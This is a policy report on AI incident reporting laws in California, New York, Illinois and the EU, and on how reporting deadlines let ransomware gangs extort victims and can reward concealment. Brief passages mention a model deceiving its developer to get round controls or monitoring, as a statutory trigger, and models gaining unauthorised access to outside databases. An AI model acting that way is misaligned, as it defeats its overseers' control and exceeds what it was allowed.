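# How mandatory AI incident reporting can help attackers or reward concealment

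## What AI incident reporting rules require

An AI incident report is a notice that a company must by law send to a public authority after one of its AI systems has failed or caused harm in a way the law defines. Aviation, medicine and computer security have had similar duties for decades, but they are new for AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The European Union has two separate duties, only one of which is fully working, and the US Congress is considering a federal one. Lawmakers want evidence of danger to reach officials in time for them to act on it. A reporting duty also changes the consequences for a company of knowing about a failure, recording it and admitting it, and it creates deadlines and documents that outsiders can exploit. The extent of these effects depends heavily on how the law is drafted.

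### The parts of a reporting rule

Six clauses do most of the work: the trigger, the reporting clock, the recipient, the required content, the penalty and the confidentiality clause.

A reporting rule's trigger determines which events a company must report. Some triggers require actual harm, while others also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found no agreement on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes a common reporting framework, counts only harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a law sets its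 fine per violation, that count can change the total a company owes.

The starting point of a reporting clock can matter more than its length. Suppose an engineer sees logs on a Monday that strongly suggest an incident, and the company confirms it a week later. If a 72-hour clock starts at confirmation, the company has until Thursday of the second week to report. If the clock starts when the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the company may already be several days late by the time it confirms the incident.

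The recipient is the authority that gets the report, and a disaster agency will read it for different purposes than a prosecutor will. The content clause sets how much the company must disclose. The penalty clause sets the punishment for a company caught not reporting, and the confidentiality clause determines whether the public can obtain the report from the authority.

| Part | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
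|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice |
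| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, any link to internal use | Same four items | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement | Commission template (draft) | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
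| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | National penalties; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Duty of confidentiality on officials | Duty of confidentiality on officials |
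| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

### California's SB 53

The pattern for the American laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It binds frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident, which is any of four events:

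- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model; whoever copies them has the model.)
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

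A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

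Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copy the weights of a leading model and nobody is hurt, the theft alone falls outside the weights category. The statute's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight theft that damages property. A theft that damages property but hurts nobody can therefore count as a critical safety incident for whistleblower protection but not for reporting.

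Developers ordinarily have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If a developer finds that such an incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As worded, the 24-hour rule does not cover every imminent threat, because it applies only once a critical safety incident exists. Most categories of incident require harm to have happened, so the rule will mainly cover danger that continues after a first injury, or a deceptive model that is about to cause one.

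The report needs little detail. The state's reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The law does not require a cause, a technical account or a repair plan. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

Members of the public can use the same channel. The Office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. All developers' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, because the Legislature found that publishing their contents could endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle. Officials may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national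 security when they do. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

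### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version, as Sidhu and colleagues note, had tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The reporting deadline was more contested. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed using California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline and a lower threshold of certainty.

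The resulting text, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), starts the reporting period either at a determination that an incident has occurred or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot extend its time simply by delaying the formal finding. A court would have to decide afterwards which facts were sufficient, with hindsight the company did not have.

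Reports in New York go to a new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The office may forward them to other public bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. It "may consider" the security risks of forwarding them, a looser standard than California's. The penalty provision, the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again for large frontier developers only. It gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, and developers can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

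Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as built on the same template as the other two. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Under the bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours run from reasonable belief alone. The more consequential difference is that reports go simultaneously to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty, so a company sends its account of the incident directly to its potential opponent in court. In New York, the oversight office decides whether to send a report to the Attorney General, and in California, developers report first to the disaster agency.

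Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks, the published documents in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It does not directly cover the reporting section. Because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could notice that a company has no working method for finding them. But the law does not explicitly instruct anyone to check whether the company reported the incidents it found.

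### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires reporting of a broader range of incidents. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring system that unlawfully discriminates could qualify without physically injuring anyone. But the definition has no equivalent of the American category for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm.

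Article 73 applies this trigger to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and safety components in regulated products. Sidhu and colleagues list its deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases. The deadlines run from awareness of the incident, but a provider must report sooner once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

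In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that make it harder to tell whether Article 73 applies today. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in technical standards and in setting up national enforcement bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product legislation. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) adds that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

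Read literally, Article 73 may already apply. But it would have very little effect, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Act creates that category in the postponed chapter. The more natural reading is that no provider has an effective duty to report before December 2027. The Commission's timetable fits this reading, since its guidance on monitoring systems after release is due by 2 September 2027. Orrick points out that if a system is high-risk only because of how it is used and is already on the market by December 2027, it comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later.

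The Omnibus also changed who receives some companies' reports. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of national authorities. These are reports on most high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and on systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority where the provider is based, so both bodies will hold it. For systems the AI Office supervises, a breach of any applicable provision of the amended Act can be fined under Article 99(4), up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

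The other European duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm also notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

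"Undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign the Code agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harms. The five-day category expressly includes the copying out of model weights, so a signatory whose weights are stolen has five days to inform the AI Office, although the same theft might never become reportable in California.

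### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national duty, but it is still a bill. In the autumn of 2026, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents, but that demand is not a statute that defines incidents and sets penalties.

Federal action could still change what companies must report to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then comply with the state's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so, but it violates the California law if it breaks that standard. New York offers a similar option but requires a copy of each report at the same time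 as federal authorities receive theirs. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits, including audits of incident reporting. A federal rule therefore might not reduce the number of offices that hold a given report.

### The case for making reports compulsory

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about how their systems fail. They can test a model before release, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that controlled tests cannot anticipate every failure that real use produces, so someone also has to collect evidence of failures after release. Company monitoring misses some of these failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. This supports California's decision to open its reporting channel to the public.

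The larger developers voluntarily publish a good deal, but California's legislators concluded that not all developers were providing reporting "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Companies have an economic reason to disclose too little. A company that admits a failure bears the embarrassment and legal risk itself, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who learn to avoid the same mistake and to people who will never know they were at risk. Requiring all developers to report at least removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose failures.

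Officials also need reports so they can respond to emergencies as they happen. A company can patch its own model, but it cannot warn hospitals, alert other developers that may have the same weakness or open a criminal investigation. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks, quick action, accountability and public trust among the aims of Article 73.

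Over time, reports can improve the law itself. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that policymakers may entrench bad policy if they write rules too early and leave people exposed if they wait too long. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence in the meantime. The need is less speculative than when the law passed, since models have now exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sympathetic to free markets, also supports this approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

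The case for AI incident reporting is well reasoned but has few results to support it. California's first official summary is not due until January 2027, New York's until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029, so nobody can yet use them to show that AI incident reports have prevented harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

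### How a rule can backfire

Criminals who have broken into a company can extort it by threatening to tell the regulator that its report is late. A report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal an unfixed weakness to anyone who steals or otherwise obtains it. Where reports invite fines and lawsuits and silence usually goes unnoticed, companies have a reason to stay silent. A reporting duty that depends on discovery or proven harm can reward strategic ignorance, the choice not to investigate or record something because knowing it would trigger the duty. It also gives staff a motive to classify a bad event as something milder. If the law punishes missing reports but not needless ones, companies may engage in defensive reporting, sending in many reports of little value. A channel open to the public also admits reports from rivals and people with a grudge. Legislators can limit the damage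 with measures such as a safe harbour, a promise to spare those who report properly some or all penalties. None of the three state reporting clauses contains one.

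## How extortionists use reporting deadlines

Criminals who steal a company's data usually threaten to publish it. A reporting deadline lets them also threaten to tell the authorities that the company missed the deadline. The best-documented case dates from November 2023, when a gang reported its own victim to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies. The case did not involve AI, but the SEC's rule has the same main parts as the AI laws, including a trigger for reporting, a deadline and penalties for missing it.

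### The complaint against MeridianLink

MeridianLink, then a listed company, provided lending software to banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders. The gang that attacked it, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, had already hit the casino company MGM Resorts. Such gangs often use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Dissent's (2023) post on the news site DataBreaches.net, *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach*, this time ALPHV copied files but did not encrypt any. MeridianLink could therefore keep operating, and the gang had to rely on the threat of exposure.

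The gang told Dissent that it had attacked on 7 November and that MeridianLink had noticed the same day, but MeridianLink said that the attack and its discovery both happened on 10 November. The gang also said that someone from the company had contacted it, but that no negotiation had followed.

On 15 November ALPHV added MeridianLink to its leak site, where it named its victims. Wiley Rein's *Ransomware Attacker Files SEC Complaint to Increase Pressure on Victim* (2023), a law firm's commentary, quotes the post. In it, ALPHV gave the company 24 hours to pay before it published all the data, and announced that it had reported the company to the SEC. In the complaint, ALPHV alleged a "significant breach" of customer data and operational information, and accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose it within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce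 important events between their regular reports.

As proof, the gang published a screenshot of the form it had filled in on the SEC's public tips and complaints page, along with the SEC's receipt. The receipt was automatic, so it showed only that the SEC had received the form.

MeridianLink confirmed that it had suffered an incident. It said it had contained the threat immediately and hired outside investigators, who had found no evidence of access to its production platforms. The gang said the company had closed the security hole only after its name appeared on the leak site. The SEC declined to comment, according to The Record's *MeridianLink confirms cyberattack after ransomware gang claims to report company to SEC* (2023). In 2024 MeridianLink told investors that no cyberattack had materially affected its business.

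The gang probably wanted to pressure this victim and future ones, and did not expect a reward from the SEC, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023). The agency pays some whistleblowers whose tips lead to large penalties, but Debevoise notes that a claimant must be a natural person and must reveal their identity.

### Why the complaint was wrong in law

The gang was about a month early, because Item 1.05 was not yet in force. Debevoise and the law firm Pinsent Masons (2023) give its starting date as 18 December 2023, and Wiley Rein gives 15 December.

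The gang also misread the deadline. The four business days run from the day a company decides that an incident is material (roughly, important to a reasonable investor), not from the attack or its discovery, as several government officials confirmed at a conference that same week. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Files SEC Complaint Over Victim's Failure to Disclose Data Breach* (2023) observed that, judging by MeridianLink's statement, the company had not yet made that decision. But companies may not unreasonably delay it, as a reader noted under Dissent's post.

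MeridianLink said it discovered the attack on Friday 10 November. Even if the four-business-day deadline had run from discovery, it would have ended on Thursday 16 November, the day after the gang announced its complaint.

A complaint can hurt its target even if it is legally wrong. Debevoise argues that the gang was trying to make an SEC investigation more likely, and an investigation is expensive, takes time and damages a company's reputation even if the company has done nothing wrong. Debevoise advised listed companies to document each decision about materiality as they make it, and not to let such a threat push them into paying or into disclosing earlier than the rule requires.

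Item 1.05 appears to still be in force as of December 2026. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, from mid-2026, cites a count of 29 companies that filed under it in the two years after the SEC clarified its scope in 2024, and another 50 that used a voluntary part of the same form. Five banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind the requirement, and their petition mentions a gang that reported its own victim. According to a summary on the legal site Free Writings, the groups repeated the request in April 2026 and asked the SEC to narrow the requirement substantially if it would not rescind it.

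They may succeed. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is reviewing corporate disclosure rules in general, and one commissioner in the current majority voted against the cyber rule in 2023. But *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists no proposal on Item 1.05 among those the agency had issued by 1 September. Another large proposal, in November, concerned executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

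### From GDPR fines to AI-written legal threats

Gangs had been using European regulators in this way for years before the MeridianLink case. The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to report many personal data breaches to an authority within 72 hours, and its fines can reach many millions of euros. *GDPR Gambit* (2023), by the cybercrime monitoring company KELA, collects examples. SunCrypt, a gang that had disappeared by 2023, told victims who did not want to pay that they would "pay 10x more to the government". Another defunct gang, Grief, cited the GDPR's article on notifying breaches. ALPHV itself had been mentioning the GDPR in its posts since 2022.

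Some gangs tailored the threat to the victim. NoEscape, which emerged in 2023, reminded a British technology company that it had once hosted a webinar about the GDPR and therefore understood the consequences. Others, such as Cloak, used standard wording about the GDPR in their ransom notes. About half of the victims Cloak listed were in Europe.

A group called Ransomed set its prices with GDPR fines in mind and called the payment a "Digital Peace Tax". The Record's *Pay our ransom instead of a GDPR fine* draws on research by the security company Flashpoint, which found demands of between €50,000 and €200,000. These were much lower than a large GDPR fine, which Flashpoint thought might make victims more willing to pay. But Flashpoint found little evidence that the attacks had taken place, and several companies on the group's site, including the credit agency TransUnion and the insurer State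 Farm, had reported no recent breach. The case is good evidence that criminals saw a market for this kind of threat, but not that anyone paid.

In September 2023, KELA found no sign that gangs were making much use of data protection laws outside Europe. Two months later, the gang in the MeridianLink case took the tactic to an American regulator and filed a complaint instead of only threatening to.

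More recent gangs contact regulators as one part of a wider pressure campaign. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, an English-speaking extortion group, notifies regulators and journalists about the extent of a theft while threatening executives and their families. The group also makes false emergency calls to send armed police to executives' homes. Some victims have reportedly paid, perhaps as much to stop the harassment as to limit the spread of the data. Because the group uses these tactics together, it is unclear how much contacting regulators contributed to the payments.

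In the newest variation, described in Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are using AI to fake your clients' legal exposure*, some gangs send victims an AI-generated document with the ransom note. The document purports to show which data the gang took, which regulators will get involved and how large the fines could be. Arran Roberts, a partner at the law firm Kennedys, said his team had logged several examples in a single week. His colleague Alexandra O'Hare described one document that estimated the fines from the worst possible reading of the data and left out everything that reduced the risk.

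These are the impressions of two lawyers at one firm, who have seen the tactic only from established, well-funded gangs. O'Hare attributed this to the cost of running large amounts of stolen data through a model. If she is right, the tactic will spread as that cost falls. The reports occasionally help the victim's investigators find files worth checking early, but Roberts treats the reports' claims "with a very healthy pinch of salt".

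### How common the threat is

A widely cited figure is that about 47% of ransomware incidents involve a threat to complain to a regulator. It comes from a survey sponsored by Semperis, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Semperis' press release, *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025), gives the sample as nearly 1,500 organisations. The full report, Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2025), adds that Semperis partnered with the research firm Censuswide and that the survey covered ten countries and eight industries. Respondents described the previous 12 months. The rate was 58% in the United States and highest in Singapore, at 66%.

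The press release calls the American figure "a 23% increase" and the Singaporean one "a jump of 40%". These percentages seem to compare each country with the international average, since 58 is 23% more than 47 and 66 is 40% more. They are therefore not evidence that the tactic was spreading.

It is also unclear what the 47% is a percentage of. The press release applies it to attacked companies. One passage of the full report applies it to attacks, and another applies it to all organisations in the study, although 22% of respondents said nobody had targeted them. Accounts of the threat also differ. In the press release, attackers threatened to complain if the victim did not report the incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Escalate to Physical Threats Against Executives* says they threatened to complain if the victim refused to pay. Only the second version describes extortion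 for money, and a company could avoid the first threat by reporting the incident as the law requires.

Another of the survey's results is a reason to treat its 47% figure with caution. Semperis found that 69% of ransomware victims had paid, while the negotiation firm Coveware put the payment rate at around 20% by the end of 2025, according to Insurance Business. The two figures cover different victims and slightly different periods, but the gap is too large to ignore. The 47% is reasonable evidence that many victims receive this threat, but it is not a precise rate, and it does not count complaints that gangs actually filed.

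### What silence is worth

A simple model shows how a reporting penalty affects the price a gang can ask. Suppose a company has hidden a breach, the deadline for reporting it has passed, and a gang offers to keep quiet for a fee. Four quantities matter:

- *L* is the cost of exposure, such as lawsuits and lost customers.
- *F* is the penalty for reporting late.
- *s* is the chance that paying really does buy the gang's silence.
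- *p* is the chance that the breach comes out anyway, for example through an employee.

If the company refuses and the gang carries out its threat, the company loses *L* + *F*. If it pays, it avoids that loss only when the gang keeps its word and nobody else reveals the breach. The chance of both is *s*(1 − *p*). The most that silence is worth to the company is therefore

*s*(1 − *p*)(*L* + *F*).

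The values below are illustrations, not estimates from real cases.

| Situation | *s* | *p* | *L* | *F* | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden breach, small penalty | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40m | $1m | $16.4m |
| Hidden breach, large penalty | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40m | $300m | $136m |
| Large penalty, unreliable gang | 0.1 | 0.2 | $40m | $300m | $27.2m |
| Large penalty, exposure likely anyway | 0.5 | 0.8 | $40m | $300m | $34m |
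| Reported on time, but in confidence | 0.5 | 0.2 | $40m | none | $16m |
| Reported on time and already public | 0.5 | 0.2 | none left | none | zero |

With a penalty of $1 million, the reporting duty adds only $0.4 million to what the gang can demand. Nearly all its leverage comes from the ordinary costs of exposure, which would exist without a reporting law. With a penalty of $300 million, the duty accounts for $120 million of the $136 million the gang can demand. A heavy penalty may persuade more companies to report, but it also increases how much a gang can demand from those that hide a breach anyway.

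A regulator weakens extortionists when it gets better at finding hidden breaches itself. If the chance that the breach will come out anyway rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of silence falls from $136 million to $34 million, because the company would probably lose the secret even if it paid. Relying on large fines while rarely finding hidden breaches strengthens extortionists.

*s* is the least certain quantity. Semperis found that 15% of victims who paid received no decryption keys or unusable ones. Another 3% got working keys but discovered that the attackers had published or misused their data anyway. The 3% probably understates broken promises, because victims may never learn that a gang has sold their files. The survey also found that 55% of the organisations that paid did so more than once, though it does not show how often the same gang came back. *s* may be very low for Scattered Lapsus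 ShinyHunters. Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B told Krebs on Security that the group's infighting and record of unreliability are reasons not to pay it.

*L* is easy to overstate because most of the loss from an attack does not belong in it. A company whose systems stop working bears that loss whether or not the attack becomes public. James Blake of the data security company Cohesity argues in TechRadar's *The dangers of quadruple blow ransomware attacks* that recovery often costs far more than any regulatory penalty, and cites MGM's estimated loss of $110 million. *L* does include the cost of lawsuits that follow publication. Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) explains that some American courts let people sue over a data breach once their information appears on the dark web, a part of the internet that criminals use to trade stolen data. Preventing publication may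 therefore prevent lawsuits, and Covington says that some companies might pay for this reason.

Newer laws make it harder to pay in secret. Covington notes that companies regulated by New York's Department of Financial Services must report a ransom payment within 24 hours and justify it within 30 days. A company that pays a gang to hide a missed report would have to disclose the payment or break a second rule, and breaking that rule would give the gang something else to reveal.

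The formula gives an upper limit, and real demands can be much lower. It assumes that the gang always carries out its threat when a victim refuses, and that the company gives no weight to funding criminals or to the legal risk of paying. Gangs also rarely know a victim's *L*. Ransomed demanded €50,000 to €200,000, far less than the sums in the table.

### Stolen model weights

The two penalties in the model roughly match the range in the AI laws. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion.

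Suppose thieves copy a leading model's weights from such a developer. The California and New York laws require the developer to report the theft only if it has led to death or injury. Otherwise, the thieves cannot plausibly accuse the developer of missing a deadline under either law, and *F* is zero for both.

Their leverage has to come from other laws. If the developer is a listed company and the theft is material to investors, Item 1.05 applies. If the thieves also took personal data, they can threaten a complaint under the GDPR. The most direct threat concerns the EU's AI Act, because developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to report the copying out of weights within five days. If a signatory discovers the theft on a Monday and hasn't reported it by the following Monday, the thieves can use the missed deadline as leverage.

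With the model's other values unchanged, silence is worth up to $136 million to this developer, compared with $16 million if no reporting law covered the theft. The true European figure would probably be lower than $136 million, because a single late report is unlikely to bring the maximum fine. The developer could also argue that the Code is voluntary and that the Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

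Thieves who hold the weights can also threaten to publish them, and reporting the theft to a regulator doesn't remove that threat. If someone's use of the stolen model later caused a death, the theft could become a critical safety incident under California law. The developer would then have to report the theft, and investigators would probably ask when the developer first learned of it.

The example of stolen weights is an inference. In the documented cases of this kind of extortion, the extortionists used securities and data protection laws, and none of the cases described here involved an AI reporting law or stolen weights. Such a case could not yet arise in New York or Illinois, where developers have no duty to report until January 2027.

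### Whether prompt reporting removes the threat

If a company reports on time, a gang has no missed deadline to complain about. Semperis suggests in its advice to victims that complying with the rules can help to "defang complaints". In the model, a timely report reduces *F* to zero.

The effect on *L* depends on who can read the report. A filing under Item 1.05 is public, so a gang can no longer charge for keeping the incident secret, although the company still suffers the losses from exposure. Reports under the AI laws go to officials in confidence. A developer that reports on time to California's disaster agency or the EU's AI Office avoids the penalty for failing to report, but a gang can still threaten to tell its customers and the press, who don't know about the incident. A confidential report cuts the value of silence from $136 million to $16 million in the example with the large penalty,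 but only from $16.4 million to $16 million in the example with the small one.

A public report can also help the gang. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise and a former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that filing during ransom talks gives the attacker "the potential upper hand" because it confirms that the theft or outage is material. He also said that attackers have explicitly cited the SEC's requirements in negotiations. Liebermann defends companies in such cases, and his firm helped prepare a letter urging the SEC to repeal the rule. His argument is plausible when a gang is unsure how valuable its stolen files are. But it applies only to the price of getting systems back or keeping data unpublished, since a gang can't demand money to keep an incident secret after the victim has announced it.

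Reporting promptly is also hard because a company under attack may not know for days what the gang took. Insurance Business describes this problem under the UK GDPR, which gives companies 72 hours to report after they become aware of a notifiable breach. A company may believe a gang's exaggerated claims and notify the regulator of something that turns out to be minor, or dismiss the claims as a bluff and miss a real deadline.

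New York's and Illinois's AI laws could make this harder still. Under Item 1.05, the clock starts with the company's own finding, and an outsider will struggle to prove when the company made it. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred can start the clock. A criminal's bare claim would probably not be enough, but a gang that emails the developer genuine evidence of a reportable incident may start the clock, and the email gives the gang a dated record of what the developer knew.

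The developer's best protection is that the required report is short. New York requires four brief items within 72 hours, and a developer can often supply them even if its investigation has barely begun.

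## How reports can leak the weakness they describe

A detailed account of a failure can show its reader how to cause the failure again. The danger depends mainly on whether the weakness is still open, so it mostly passes once users have installed a fix. An attacker can try to get the report while the authority stores it, when officials pass it on, or from whatever somebody later publishes. In some countries, the authority itself may be the attacker. The cases that follow come from software security and financial regulation, and none arose under an AI reporting law.

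### Reporting before a fix exists

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, makes companies report unusually early. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in a product they sell in the EU. The legal definition, quoted in Compass Security's guide *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability without the system owner's permission.

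*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that a vulnerability is being exploited, then general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other corrective measure becomes available. Writing, testing and distributing a patch often takes longer than three days, so officials will regularly hold notices about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and nobody can yet fix.

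The notices go through a single online platform to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. Because the notices go to authorities, Brombach is mistaken in describing them as public reports. ENISA says the platform has security measures to protect confidentiality.

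In October 2023, when the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts from companies, universities and campaign groups objected to the 24-hour duty in an open letter. They expected it to give many government agencies a running database of unpatched vulnerabilities, which spies and criminals would try to steal. They also feared that governments would use the notices for surveillance and hacking, and that good-faith researchers would report fewer flaws to manufacturers if the details might reach a government. They wanted a deadline of 72 hours after a fix became public, and a ban on using the notices for intelligence or offensive purposes.

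A good reply to the first objection is that the duty applies only when somebody is already exploiting the vulnerability, so at least one attacker knows about it and silence protects that attacker. If warned, a hospital can disconnect the product or watch it more closely before a patch exists. The reply is weaker when a single spy agency is using the flaw against only a few targets. If a notice about that flaw leaked to criminals, the number of victims could grow from a handful to thousands.

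EU negotiators agreed on the final law about two months after the letter. It kept the 24-hour deadline, but the early warning due by then needs to contain little more than the fact that the vulnerability is being exploited and the countries where the product is on sale. The 72-hour notice covers the general nature of the vulnerability, and the manufacturer can mark how sensitive the information is. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that first receives a notice may delay passing it on. According to ENISA, a separate Commission regulation from 2026 specifies the conditions for such a delay. The negotiators did not adopt the proposed ban on intelligence use.

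Every additional office that holds a notice is another place to steal it from. If each of *n* offices has an independent chance *q* of leaking its files in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

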